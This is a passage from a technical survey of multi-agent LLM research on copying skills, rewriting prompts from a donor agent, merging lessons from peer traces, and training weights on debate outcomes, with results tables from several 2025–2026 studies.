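Agents can improve a skill file, but not a bandit's options. In the main experiment, agents wrote, revised and exchanged skills for IFBench, a benchmark in which each answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. Jha and colleagues used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and ran six populations of five agents for each condition.

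All the agents practised on the same 100 examples for 49 rounds. An agent could revise a skill with OpenEvolve, a program that has a model propose changes and scores them on the practice examples. It could also test a skill again or leave its skills unchanged. A social agent could instead copy the skill a peer had just used, along with its practice score, and later revise the copy. Because all the agents had the same examples, copying a skill gave an agent the result of a peer's search but no information from new problems. Jha and colleagues then tested the skills on 200 examples not used in practice, counting an answer as correct only if it met every constraint.

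| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that social agents spent copying | 35.9% | 8.4% |
| Social minus solo accuracy, averaged over the run | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Social minus solo accuracy at the end | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Social minus solo accuracy at matched cost | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Lineages at the end, social and solo | 1 and 4.83 | 2.33 and 5 |

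Neither model's advantage from copying at matched cost is statistically significant. With six populations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B and from about −1.2 to 3.2 for GLM. In earlier runs with single agents, evolving a skill raised each model's accuracy by about six points. Copying therefore added little or nothing for GPT-OSS-120B, but for GLM it could have added up to about half that much.

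The two models used their peers differently. GLM's agents copied seldom and mostly early. They reached good skills sooner than solo agents, though the solo agents had largely caught up by the end. GPT-OSS-120B's agents copied throughout and revised less, which saved 17 million tokens per population, about a third of what solo agents used for learning. Some of this gain in efficiency comes from the rules of the experiment, because a revised skill has to be tested on all 100 examples and a copied one doesn't.

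A *lineage* is all the skills that descend from one first revision of the shared starting file. Solo populations ended with about five lineages, one for each agent. GPT-OSS-120B's social populations ended with one on average, so all five agents were using skills descended from the same first revision.

The surviving idea may not have been the best of the five, because frequent copying in so small a group removes lineages by chance alone. A rough calculation suggests that if agents copied peers at random in 36% of rounds and always adopted what they copied, their skills would trace back to one ancestor within about nine rounds. At GLM's rate, this would take nearly 40 rounds. These figures fit the outcome fairly well, but they are only a guide because real agents keep their older skills and can return to them.

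Skills within a lineage can still differ, and agents did build on what they copied. By the end, 83% of the skills in GPT-OSS-120B's social populations and 57% in GLM's had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. But copying spread the revisions over several agents without increasing the number each skill went through. The average skill had been through 3.5 revisions in GPT-OSS-120B's social populations and 3.7 in its solo ones. For GLM, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7.

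### When to copy, and whom

GLM's early copying suggested that a little copying at the start might be best. Jha and colleagues tested this by giving every agent exactly four chances to copy, either all in the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the run. GLM's agents instead finished 2.42 points higher when they spread their copying out than when they did it early, and 3.00 points higher than solo agents. GPT-OSS-120B's results were in the same direction but were not significant.

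The likely explanation is that peers need time to produce skills worth copying. When GLM's agents copied early, 21% of the skills they got were the starting file that every agent already had. When copying was spread over the run, only 4% were. The three-point lead in final accuracy over solo agents is the best result for copying in these experiments, but Jha and colleagues did not hold total spending equal in this comparison.

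They also replaced the models' decision with a simple rule, which chose in each round whether an agent would revise its own skill or copy a particular peer. One version of the rule favoured sources that had scored well, and the other chose at random. OpenEvolve then selected the highest-scoring skill. Agents under either version used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than solo agents that left all these decisions to OpenEvolve, and their final accuracy was within 1.03 points of the solo agents' accuracy.

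If the random rule gave an agent and its four peers equal chances, the agent would revise its own skill in only one round out of five, which would account for most of the saving. Most of the solo agents' work was apparently duplication, since all five were searching for much the same thing on the same 100 examples. Jha and colleagues found that, at equal spending, GLM's agents scored 1.56 points higher with the random rule than solo (standard error 0.36). This difference is significant on its own, but they made several such comparisons and didn't correct for that.

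Choosing peers by score was not clearly better than choosing them at random. Copying had already left the peers with almost the same practice scores by the time an agent chose among them. Under the score-based rule, the spread among the four available peers averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 points. When the models chose for themselves, both tended to copy the peers at the top of the list, who had no measurable advantage in score. The list was always in the same order, so agents may have preferred whichever names came first.

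### Rewriting a prompt with a donor's help

An agent can use a peer's instructions by copying a whole skill, or by taking parts of it and keeping the rest of its own. SAGE, the system in *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Quamar, Tastan and colleagues, 2026), takes parts anew for every problem.

SAGE gives each of four agents a different role, such as algebra specialist or sceptical checker. The agents answer the problem separately. The system scores each answer by how many other agents agree with it and whether the agent reaches it again when continuing from the first 60% of its own solution. Some agents then review one another's solutions and may revise their own. The agent with the best-supported result becomes the *donor*. Each of the other agents uses its model to rewrite its own prompt, adding useful habits from the donor's prompt while keeping its role. Finally,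 the agents discuss the problem for up to three rounds and vote.

During the rewriting, the model receives only the two prompts, not the problem or anyone's solution, so it can't put an answer in the new prompt. This is nearly the opposite of *AgentPSO*'s reflection step, which uses peers' solutions but not their prompts.

Quamar and colleagues give an example in which the agents had to translate "Kevin is introduced to José by Wilma" into logical notation. The algebra specialist swapped Kevin and José. The sceptical checker became the donor, and the specialist's new prompt included the advice to "Double-check variable assignments for logical consistency." In the discussion that followed, the specialist read wrong answers from two peers, one of them the donor, and still corrected its own. The donor had been using the sceptical prompt all along, so a prompt can evidently help the agent that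 borrows it more than the agent it came from. Over three runs, SAGE got this question right every time with rewriting and once without it.

The average results on six benchmarks show the same effect on a smaller scale.

| Whose prompt guides the rewriting | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (agents keep their own prompts) | 56.21% | 72.90% |
| A random teammate's | 56.72% | not tested |
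| The donor's | 58.31% | 75.08% |

Rewriting from the donor's prompt added 2.1 to 2.2 points, more than the variation between the three runs would readily explain. Rewriting from a random teammate's prompt added half a point, well within that variation. So the gain seems to have depended on whose prompt the agents borrowed, and did not come merely from giving them longer or more careful prompts.

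One result does not fit this well. On GPQA's science questions, the system did not favor any role as donor, and Quamar and colleagues call its choice effectively random. Yet for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest gain from rewriting was on GPQA, at 4.2 points. GPQA scores varied a lot between runs, so this may be chance.

Single agents scored 53.64% with Qwen and 67.54% with Ministral, so more than half of SAGE's lead over them comes from reviewing, discussion and voting. SAGE can also take 27 calls to the model before the discussion starts, while a single agent needs one, and Quamar and colleagues did not match compute across the methods they compared.

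All four agents in these tests ran on the same model. In a mixed team of nine, with three agents on each of three models, agents on the strongest model made up 72% of the donors on grade-school word problems and 65% on MMLU. The team averaged 82.5% on the two benchmarks, compared with 85.1% for nine agents all on the strongest model. With help, the weaker agents came fairly close to the strongest model but did not improve on it.

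Passing instructions between models can also do harm. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models unchanged skills that already worked well for a strong model. In six of eight set-ups, the weaker agents did worse than with no skill at all. GPT-5.4-mini completed 48.0% of a set of spreadsheet tasks without the skill and 39.5% with it, while the larger GPT-5.4 improved from 59.0% to 67.5% with the skill. Lan and colleagues attribute this to inspections and checks that the skill never mentions, which the strong model carries out anyway and the weak model leaves out.

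They repaired the skills by comparing traces of the strong and weak agents' work and writing the missing steps into the text. GPT-5.4-mini then completed 51.5% of the spreadsheet tasks, and the repaired skills matched or beat every other method tested in all eight set-ups. The original instructions had left out some of what made them work, and the traces supplied it. However, a much stronger model is more of a teacher than a peer. Agents that share a model, as in Jha and colleagues' populations, should leave fewer such gaps.

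### Cheap copies and lost discoveries

The best argument for copying is that it saves search. When five agents work on the same examples and one finds a good skill, the other four would waste millions of tokens finding it again. Under simple rules, agents reached nearly the same accuracy with less than a quarter of the learning tokens. Someone with a fixed budget and a narrow task would have good reason to let agents copy.

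The harm from losing lineages is harder to estimate. It did not visibly lower accuracy on IFBench, where there may not have been much left to discover after the first good revision. On a task with many separate tricks to find, five agents refining one idea would probably miss more of them. Losing lineages would also matter more in a group that votes. Jha and colleagues scored their agents individually, whereas much of *AgentPSO*'s advantage came from combining agents that make different mistakes. Its agents' skills converged only partly.

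Copying need not reduce discovery if agents can agree on who will search where. Jha and colleagues' agents could not do this, because they could copy a peer's skill but not send a message. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues gave 13 more recent models a message board. Groups of five agents, all running the same model, had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each agent could test only eight inputs per function. Their instructions mentioned the board but did not tell them to use it or say that they all had the same functions.

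Three models scored substantially higher with the board than without it. Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 to 0.943, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and OpenAI's Sol and Astra rose by 0.113 and 0.104. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their tests until it had worked out which inputs mattered, and the group then tested different inputs. The other ten models gained little or nothing. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, mostly solved the problems alone and posted its results at the end, when nobody was likely to read them.

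Each group had the same number of tests with and without the board, so Argon's gain is a large social advantage if tests are the resource that matters. Eichhorn and colleagues did not match the number of tokens. The agents also shared measurements and findings, not skills, and pooling 40 measurements is bound to help when eight are too few. When each agent had 32 tests per function, Sol and Astra gained almost nothing from the board. Still, the results suggest that Jha and colleagues' disappointing bandit scores are partly due to the small models they used, and that stronger models can both organise a search and copy its results.

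### Why the effect of hiding instructions is still unknown

*AgentPSO* still needs a two-way experiment on instructions and traces, and each of the two main studies covers only half of it. In Jha and colleagues' populations, no agent sees a peer's traces, and the study compares agents that can see peers' skills with agents that can't. The agents that can see skills also learn their peers' scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instructions. And because agents can run a copied skill unchanged, the result provides little evidence about a system in which they read a peer's skill only as material for revising their own.

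SAGE comes closer because its agents read one another's full solutions whether or not they rewrite their prompts. Its ablation therefore shows what a peer's instruction adds when traces are already available. The instruction adds about two points, which counts against hiding instructions. But Quamar and colleagues fixed the nine role prompts in advance, without tuning them to a benchmark score. A general description of how an algebra specialist works contains few phrases that only help raise a score, the kind Hwang and colleagues wanted to keep agents from copying.

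SAGE's agents also discard their new prompts after each problem, so the two-point gain is on the current problem and doesn't show whether borrowing a peer's instruction better prepares an agent for the next one.

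## Turning peer traces into general lessons

A peer's trace is a single worked example. To use it on new problems, an agent must find a general rule that it illustrates. *AgentPSO*'s Reflect step attempts this in one model call. Other systems use as many as five steps: selecting traces, diagnosing why each attempt succeeded or failed, writing a lesson, merging it with others, and screening the result on new tasks. Any of these steps can produce a procedure for one task instead of a general rule.

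### How a lesson becomes a recipe

The choice of traces limits what the later steps can find. Suppose every trace solves a problem about a treasure chest in which there are fewer rubies than diamonds and the number of emeralds is a multiple of the number of rubies. The rule "subtract, multiply, add" then fits the traces as well as "work out each quantity from the one it refers to", and reading the traces carefully won't show which rule is the real one.

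Whether the attempts succeeded also matters. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from their own failures, with no feedback on the outcome. The agents could then solve some of the tasks they had failed but rarely improved on new ones. Learning from successes helped more on new tasks. The comparison isn't clean, because the successes came from tasks the agent solved reliably and the failures from tasks it had failed all three times. Still, a success contains a complete working procedure, while a failure may reveal only one thing to avoid.

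Diagnosing a failure is difficult because traces differ in many ways at once. In the treasure-chest problem, Agent A used algebra and Agent B didn't, so A could conclude that algebra was the mistake. Zhao and colleagues manually reviewed updates that Qwen3.5-27B stored after failing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. In one set-up, 46.5% of the reviewed updates gave a wrong cause for the failure, and 41.3% recommended something that had contributed to it.

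A model diagnoses failures better when it can check its explanations. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) compared an analyst that read only the log of a failed spreadsheet task with one that could also open the files, see the correct answer and test a fix. The two clearly disagreed on 18 of 33 failures. When the log contained a parsing error, the log-only analyst named it as the main cause 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the other analyst.

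A model can also turn a sound observation into a bad lesson. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one agent had reason to go back before starting a new search, but it stored this as advice to always go back from a results page. Other lessons were correct but too narrow. When the researchers kept only lessons they had verified by hand, agents recovered slightly more of the original tasks in all five set-ups, but in four of the five they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons.

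Merging should remove details that only one trace supports, but it can also remove a condition that matters. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a task, one about items a user had "liked and downloaded" and the other about items "liked or downloaded". The merged skill kept only one of these conditions, and in two set-ups agents did worse on these tasks with their skills than without them.

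Screening can catch a lesson that is only a task-specific recipe if it tests the lesson on new tasks, but not otherwise. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a model that did not attempt the task compares four traces from two other models, and both of those models must approve a lesson before the system stores it. Their votes can stop a lesson that misreads the traces, but probably not one that fits only those traces. Testing on new tasks also shows whether a lesson causes new failures. When Ni and colleagues added lessons to a skill one at a time, one addition fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke 46.

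### Merging notes across agents

In *Federation over Text*, Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents share lessons without seeing one another's full traces. Each agent gets its own task from PinchBench, a set of everyday jobs such as web research and sorting email. After attempting it, the agent writes short notes on the techniques it used and when to apply them. A central model groups similar notes, works out how they relate, and writes a library of general insights, which all the agents receive for the next round. One note can contribute to several insights, so a technique from one field can support a rule in another. Nobody tells the agents or the central model which attempts succeeded.

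After five rounds on 23 tasks, Yao and colleagues used held-out PinchBench tasks to test what the agents had gathered.

| What agents had on new tasks | Length in tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 84.68% |
| All agents' notes, pooled | 28,000 | 76.88% |
| Notes merged separately for each agent | 40,000 | 77.42% |
| Notes merged across agents | 2,000 | 92.20% |

Notes merged across agents raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with no notes. The percentages are consistent with a set of 124 tasks, so the gain would be about nine more successes. Agents did worse with either of the other two kinds of notes than with none, which accounts for about half of the merged notes' 15-point lead over those two kinds.

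Pooling does harm partly because it passes on mistakes. An agent that had to summarise emails noted that it could pick out the relevant ones by filename, which fails when filenames are vague. The merged library includes this technique only for narrowing the search, and adds that the agent must read the files it selects. Yao and colleagues also gave notes from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to DeepSeek V4 Flash. The pooled notes lowered DeepSeek's success rate on new tasks from 84.68% to 69.35%, but a library merged from Gemini's notes raised it to 87.37%.

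The gain from the merged library seems to depend on comparing notes from different tasks. The library is also much shorter, which could help because a long prompt full of irrelevant notes can distract an agent, but brevity alone didn't help. Two standard methods of compressing the notes gave success rates of 75.54% and 67.74%, and retrieving up to about 4,000 tokens of relevant notes gave 75.81%. When Yao and colleagues left out the step that works out how notes relate, the central model still wrote a library of about 2,000 tokens, but success fell to 83.60%, roughly the level without notes.

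That also explains why merging within each agent did badly. Each agent had only one task, so its five rounds of notes gave it no other task to compare. A single agent working through all 23 tasks would have had the same variety without any peers, but Yao and colleagues did not run their merging step on such an agent. The best method that updated a memory from task to task reached 86.56%, but it also differed from theirs in other ways. Their result is good evidence for merging lessons from varied tasks, but weaker evidence that the lessons need to come from peers.

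A larger experiment used 2,500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solved 2.5% of them on its own, so nearly all the notes came from wrong solutions. Even so, the merged library raised the model's accuracy from 53.54% to 69.02% on the science questions of GPQA, and from 32.32% to 43.32% on programming problems. On the 2026 AIME, the model solved an average of four more problems out of 30. Pooled notes brought smaller gains on all three tests.

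This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents learn little of general use from failures, unless the insights depend little on the particular failures. In Yao and colleagues' example, an AIME problem about red and blue marbles in an urn, the agent without the library found the correct relation between the two numbers but then forgot that it had to find their total. One insight that helped was to "Clearly define the problem by listing all filtering criteria". A capable model could write that advice without reading any traces, and a weak model might still benefit from it.

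For these tasks, Yao and colleagues did not compare the library with one written from general knowledge, but they did make a similar comparison for research ideas. A human evaluator judged that insights merged from one year's machine-learning papers could have guided 28 of 50 papers from the following year, compared with 20 for insights that a model wrote from a list of keywords.

### One skill from many traces

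Ni and colleagues also merge lessons from many tasks, but their method uses correctness labels. A model first attempts 200 spreadsheet tasks. Up to 128 copies of it then work in parallel, each reading one trace and proposing an edit to the same starting skill. The model merges these edits up to 32 at a time, following instructions to prefer recurring patterns and drop one-off details. It puts rarer advice in separate files that an agent can open if needed.

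In one run with 323 proposed edits, 55% involved recalculating formulas after changing a sheet, and 16% involved safe structural changes, such as deleting rows from the bottom up. Deleting from the bottom up is a good example of a general lesson because it applies to any spreadsheet and prevents a specific error. Deleting row 3 first would move row 8 up to row 7, so a later deletion of row 8 would remove the wrong row.

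The usual alternative is to edit the skill as each trace arrives. Later analysts then read a skill that earlier traces have already changed, so the result depends on the order of the traces. Ni and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same failed attempts and tested the skills on 200 new tasks with two Qwen models, which have 122 billion and 35 billion weights.

| How the model updated the skill | 122B model | 35B model | Time taken |
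|---|---|---|---|
| After every trace | 61.83% | 26.00% | 60 minutes |
| After every four traces | 59.00% | 26.17% | 15 minutes |
| From all traces in parallel | 65.83% | 27.00% | 3 minutes |

The time saving is clear, but the difference in quality is less certain. Four points is eight tasks out of 200, and the gain from the parallel skill had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. On a larger set of spreadsheet tasks, the 35B model did slightly better with the skill updated after every trace. In mathematics, sequential editing could lower accuracy substantially. On the 2026 AIME, the 35B model scored 83.3% with no skill, 68.3% with a skill updated every four traces, and 88.3% with the parallel skill.

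One merged skill also helped the agent more than a store of separate lessons. ReasoningBank, a memory system, gave the agent the stored lesson most similar to its current task. With ReasoningBank, the 122B model solved 56.00% of the new spreadsheet tasks and the 35B model solved 20.50%. With skills merged from the same traces, they solved 69.83% and 29.67%. On mathematics and questions about scanned documents, the merged skills led by 0.9 to 7.5 points. The test somewhat favours the merged skills, because each gave the agent a whole set of procedures, while ReasoningBank gave it only one lesson.

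Ni and colleagues then tested whether the skills worked with other models and other tasks. In the most striking result, a skill that the 35B model wrote from its own failures raised the 122B model's score on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, by 57.65 points to 81.38%. But the skill added only one point on new tasks of the kind it came from, and it lowered another spreadsheet score by 7.7 points. Anthropic's human-written spreadsheet skill, which used none of these traces, took the 122B model to 74.68% on WikiTableQuestions. The model had therefore probably lacked a basic way of working with the files rather than an ability to reason about tables.

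Other transfer results were mixed. One skill built from successes lowered the WikiTableQuestions score by 10.35 points, and mathematics skills changed AIME scores by between −1.2 and +5.5 points. Skills for PDF, slide and Word files raised success on held-out tasks by 7.8 to 16.3 points.

Ni and colleagues tested a skill that the 122B model wrote from general knowledge, without traces. The model scored 26.17% with it, slightly below its 27.67% with no skill. Adding lessons from traces raised the score to 40.17%. This suggests that the traces mattered, but the model wrote the first skill in a single draft, while the second also drew on many separate analyses, correctness labels and, for failures, access to the right answers.

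### Did the traces cause the gain?

A model that writes notes for an agent, tests them and keeps the best can improve the agent without learning anything from its traces. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, Mitra and Saluja (2026) measured how much this process achieves without traces. Their agent, the small model Qwen3.5-9B, handled customer service for a simulated shop. A larger teacher model read the agent's failures, wrote notes for it, and kept those that improved its score on development examples. In the control condition, the same teacher had the same procedure, prompts, budget limits and score feedback, but received a fixed sentence instead of the agent's traces.

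Mitra and Saluja tested the notes on 2,997 generated decisions, such as whether to change a customer's address or ask a question first. The agent got 70.3% right with no notes, 76.8% with notes written without traces, and 80.9% with notes based on traces of its failures. Notes written without traces produced about 60% of the total gain. The traces added another 4.0 points (95% interval 2.3 to 5.7). Mitra and Saluja had decided before the experiment that an improvement of five points would be worthwhile.

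Even the four points don't show that the teacher discovered a rule in the traces, because both versions of its task description already stated the rules the agent was meant to follow. The failures may have helped the teacher phrase those rules so that a small model would follow them.

The notes did not demonstrably improve the agent's success rate in complete customer-service conversations. It succeeded in 82.9% of conversations without them and 81.6% with them, and the interval for the difference runs from −5.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The notes did stop the agent from changing the items in an order before the address, a mistake it made in six conversations without them. But those six were only 1.3% of the 456 conversations, so correcting the mistake could not have raised the score much.

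Mitra and Saluja also tested lessons for using software tools. None of the eight lessons written from traces passed their screen, but one written without traces did, with an estimated gain of 4.9 points. On new tasks, however, the agent scored 0.3 points lower with that lesson than without it. A neutral note, telling the agent only to handle each request using the available functions as needed, raised the score by 4.5 points, more than either set of lessons. That figure is uncertain because Mitra and Saluja did not correct it for multiple comparisons, and an audit found scoring defects in 146 of the 240 test items. Still, it shows why lessons should be compared with a neutral note as well as with no note.

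Other comparisons at equal budgets are similarly discouraging. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports a tie on ALFWorld, where agents succeeded 64.2% of the time with their original set-up, 64.2% after a search that rewrote their instructions, and 65.7% after one that also revised other parts of the set-up. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares such rewriting with using the same budget for more attempts at each task. According to Mitra and Saluja, the rewriting did not beat independent attempts.

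Chalef and colleagues address the same question by looking at which tasks improved. They work at Zep AI, which offers the service they tested. A strong teacher, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each task, the service turned the teacher's verified successes into skills, and three weaker models then attempted the same tasks. Skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

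On a banking benchmark, almost all of the gain came from tasks the teacher could solve:

| Teacher's result in four attempts | Number of tasks | Weaker models' gain from skills |
|---|---|---|
| Always passed | 40 | 17.0 points |
| Passed one to three times | 27 | 5.0 points |
| Never passed | 30 | 0.6 points |

The skills also included the names of hidden tools that an agent would otherwise have to find in the bank's documents, so some of the 17 points may come from passing on those names rather than from a better procedure. The three groups also differ in difficulty, since weaker models have less chance to improve on tasks that a strong teacher fails.

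AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, provides a closer comparison because its tasks come in groups of three that differ mainly in their details, like the two treasure chests. When a skill drew on the teacher's trace for a task, the weaker models gained 5.9 to 22.2 points on that task. On other tasks in the same groups, their scores changed by between −1.4 and 2.1 points in eight of nine set-ups, which looks like agents repeating a solution. In the ninth, GPT-6 Luna at low effort gained 9.0 points. It also had the lowest score without skills, so the other set-ups may have had little room to improve.

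Better evidence of transfer comes from ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B practised on 204 household games, and the service turned its successes into 22 skills. In rooms it had never seen, the skills raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. But the prompt in that test contained one solved example, which was often for the wrong type of task. When Chalef and colleagues supplied an example of the right type instead, Qwen3-8B reached 74.6% without any skills and 82.8% with them. One well-chosen trace could therefore provide most of the first gain.

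Chalef and colleagues also report gains of 2.0 to 5.6 points on office tasks that the teacher had failed, although the longer prompt and an extra tool for reading skills could have contributed. They say their results do not conclusively establish transfer.

### The control without peer traces

To find out what peers' traces contribute, an experimenter needs, for comparison, lessons written by the same model with the same budget and feedback but without those traces. Adding one component at a time would also show how much each of the other sources of improvement contributes.

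| What the agent receives | What the gain over the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| No lessons | Starting point |
| A neutral note | The effect of any extra text |
| Lessons written without traces | The writer's own knowledge and the search for high-scoring text |
| Lessons from the agent's own traces | Experience of the tasks |
| Lessons from its own and its peers' traces | The peers' work |

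In the last three rows, the writer should propose the same number of lessons, be scored on the same practice problems, and use the same rule for keeping a lesson. Equal limits don't guarantee an equal search, as Mitra and Saluja acknowledge about their own control, so the experimenter should also record how many lessons the writer actually tries. The final test should use new tasks, a checker that accepts every correct answer, and far more problems than the 200 in *AgentPSO*'s DeepMath test, because a test of that size could easily miss a four-point gain.

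The last two rows should use the same number of traces, since more examples could help regardless of who produced them. An *AgentPSO* agent reads ten of its own traces and 30 from its peers, so its control would read 40 of its own, from four attempts at each problem. This takes more compute, because four agents that share traces need only 40 attempts in total, whereas four that don't share need 160. A second control should therefore match the group's total compute. The first control would show whether an agent can learn something from its peers' traces that it can't learn from its own, and the second would show whether sharing lets agents learn the same thing with less compute.

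None of these studies covers the whole table. Mitra and Saluja cover the first four rows for tool use and the same rows except the neutral note for customer service, but their agent has no peers. Yao and colleagues compare merging within agents to merging across them, but they don't give both the same variety of tasks.

The answer may also depend on whether the peers use the same model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research tasks and found that GLM and LongCat each did better with lessons from their own work than with lessons from the other's. GLM's average score rose by 0.040 with its own lessons and fell by 0.012 with LongCat's. This isn't a general rule, since Yao et al. and Ni et al. both found lessons that helped other models. Still, an experiment that mixes models should report each pairing separately.

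## Training model weights on peer traces

Training on peers' traces changes the model's weights, whereas writing a lesson adds notes to the agent's prompt. The trained agent doesn't need those notes, but nobody can read the weights to check whether it learned a method or a trick.

Usually a stronger teacher model writes the traces and a smaller student trains on them, which is called *distillation*. Peers have no teacher, so they need another way to choose which traces to train on. Two recent methods use the group's own answers to make that choice.

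### From a debate to training data

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Three copies of a small model debate each problem for two rounds. MACA treats traces that end in the majority's answer as good training examples and the rest as bad ones. It never uses the correct answer to the problem.

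Suppose two copies of the model answer 595 gems to the treasure-chest problem and one answers 560. Let y⁺ be a trace that reaches the majority answer, 595, and y⁻ a trace that reaches 560. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model writes trace y in response to prompt x, which contains the problem and the peers' first solutions. Samanta and colleagues compared several ways to train on such traces.

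Imitation, or *supervised fine-tuning*, makes the majority traces more likely and ignores the trace with 560:

loss = −log p(y⁺ | x)

*Preference learning* uses both kinds of trace. One version, DPO, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, p₀:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1 here, scales the comparison. Before training, both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training moves them to 5 and −5, so that the model gives the 595 trace a higher probability than before and the 560 trace a lower one, the loss falls to 0.31. A variant called KTO scores each trace separately, which helps when majority traces far outnumber minority ones.

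*Reinforcement learning* has the model write new solutions and rewards the good ones. In the version called GRPO, the reward R is 1 if a solution ends in the debate's majority answer and 0 if it doesn't:

loss = −(R − average R) × log p(y | x) + a penalty for drifting from p₀

If six of eight new solutions end in 595, each of those six gets a weight of 0.25 and each of the other two gets −0.75. The model reads its peers' solutions in the prompt but trains only on the steps it wrote itself.

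### Preferences worked better than imitation

Samanta and colleagues trained four models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, on 1,500 problems from each of three mathematics datasets and tested them on 500 other problems from the same dataset. These are averages over the 12 pairings of a model with a dataset:

| Training | One agent alone | Vote after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 31.8% | 47.8% |
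| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 38.6% | 55.8% |
| Preferences (KTO) | 44.2% | 59.0% |
| Preferences (DPO) | 46.6% | 59.2% |

Imitation did not improve agents working alone, while DPO added almost 14 points. The pattern did not hold for every model. Phi-4B, for instance, gained nothing from DPO on two of the three datasets and did better with GRPO.

Samanta and colleagues attribute the advantage of DPO and KTO over imitation to the contrast between whole traces, which gives the model information about every step instead of a single mark for the answer. But as they describe the algorithm, an agent that learns by imitation trains only on its own majority traces, while DPO and KTO pool the traces of all three agents. Some of the advantage may therefore come from access to the peers' traces.

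The debate itself seems to have helped. Single agents gained an average of 13.3 points over eight pairings when Samanta and colleagues trained them with the debate, but 5.7 when they applied DPO to the majority among first answers, before any discussion. The two versions were not matched for compute, since the one with debate used 0.73 to 1.68 GPU hours and the other 0.075 to 0.58. Training can still save compute overall if the agents no longer need to debate afterwards. In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee trained single models to debate internally, and these matched or beat real debates with up to 93% fewer tokens.

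The MACA results include tests of transfer to subjects not used in training. After DPO on all three mathematics datasets, Qwen-2B's score rose from 3.8% to 63.4% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and from 0.5% to 16.8% on GPQA's science questions.

Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so a starting score of 0.5% means the model mostly failed to give a readable answer. Samanta and colleagues had limited every response to 256 tokens and accepted only answers inside a particular box. With 512 tokens, Qwen-2B and Llama-3B both reached 23.7% on GPQA after training, still no better than guessing. On CommonsenseQA, Samanta and colleagues attribute 38.2 points of Qwen's 59.6-point gain to better formatting and, in a separate calculation, 18.6 points to finishing within the limit. The two estimates may overlap, but if they don't, less than three points of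 the gain could come from better reasoning.

The evidence from mathematics is stronger. When responses could run to 2,048 tokens and none were cut off, training still raised Qwen-2B from 50.8% to 75.5% on grade-school problems and from 48.2% to 54.4% on MATH. On SVAMP, a set of reworded arithmetic problems not used in training, Qwen gained 20.0 points and Llama 3.0 with responses limited to 512 tokens. The answers are numbers, so lucky guesses can't explain much of the improvement, though the boxed answer format may still account for part of it.

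### Weighting answers by what they predict

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a measure of how well one answer predicts another. Three models from different families answer in turn, and each is given the answers before its own. The last answer, y_N, becomes the reference because the model that produced it was given all the others. The order of the models changes between passes through the problems.

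Each earlier answer y_i then gets a score, which the model that wrote it calculates:

r = log p(y_N | x, y_i) − log p(y_N | x)

The score is high if having y_i in view makes the reference more likely. It sets the weight of that model's update:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(r/3))

Suppose the reference ends in 595. Agent B's solution makes the reference 20 times as likely, so r is about 3 and the weight is 0.27. Agent A's solution, which ends in 225, makes the reference one-twentieth as likely, so r is about −3 and the weight is 0.73. Feng and colleagues reason that A disagrees with the group and should change more.

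The formula doesn't obviously achieve that. The weight multiplies the ordinary imitation loss on the model's *own* answer, and minimising that loss makes the answer more likely. A would train with nearly three times B's weight, but on a solution that ends in 225.

Accuracy still rose, from 35.3% before training to 38.5% after, averaged over three models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary self-training, in which each model imitates its own answers without peers, reached 35.5%, and imitating solutions that agreed with a majority vote reached 35.8%. This may be because the models write better solutions after reading their peers' and benefit from training on those solutions, regardless of the weights. A version with equal weights would test this, but the reported comparisons don't include one.

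The results also do not show transfer to unseen questions. The models trained on the same benchmark questions they were later tested on, though without the answers, and Feng and colleagues leave tests on held-out questions to future work. The supervised baselines lacked this advantage because they trained on problems from a different collection.

### When the majority is wrong

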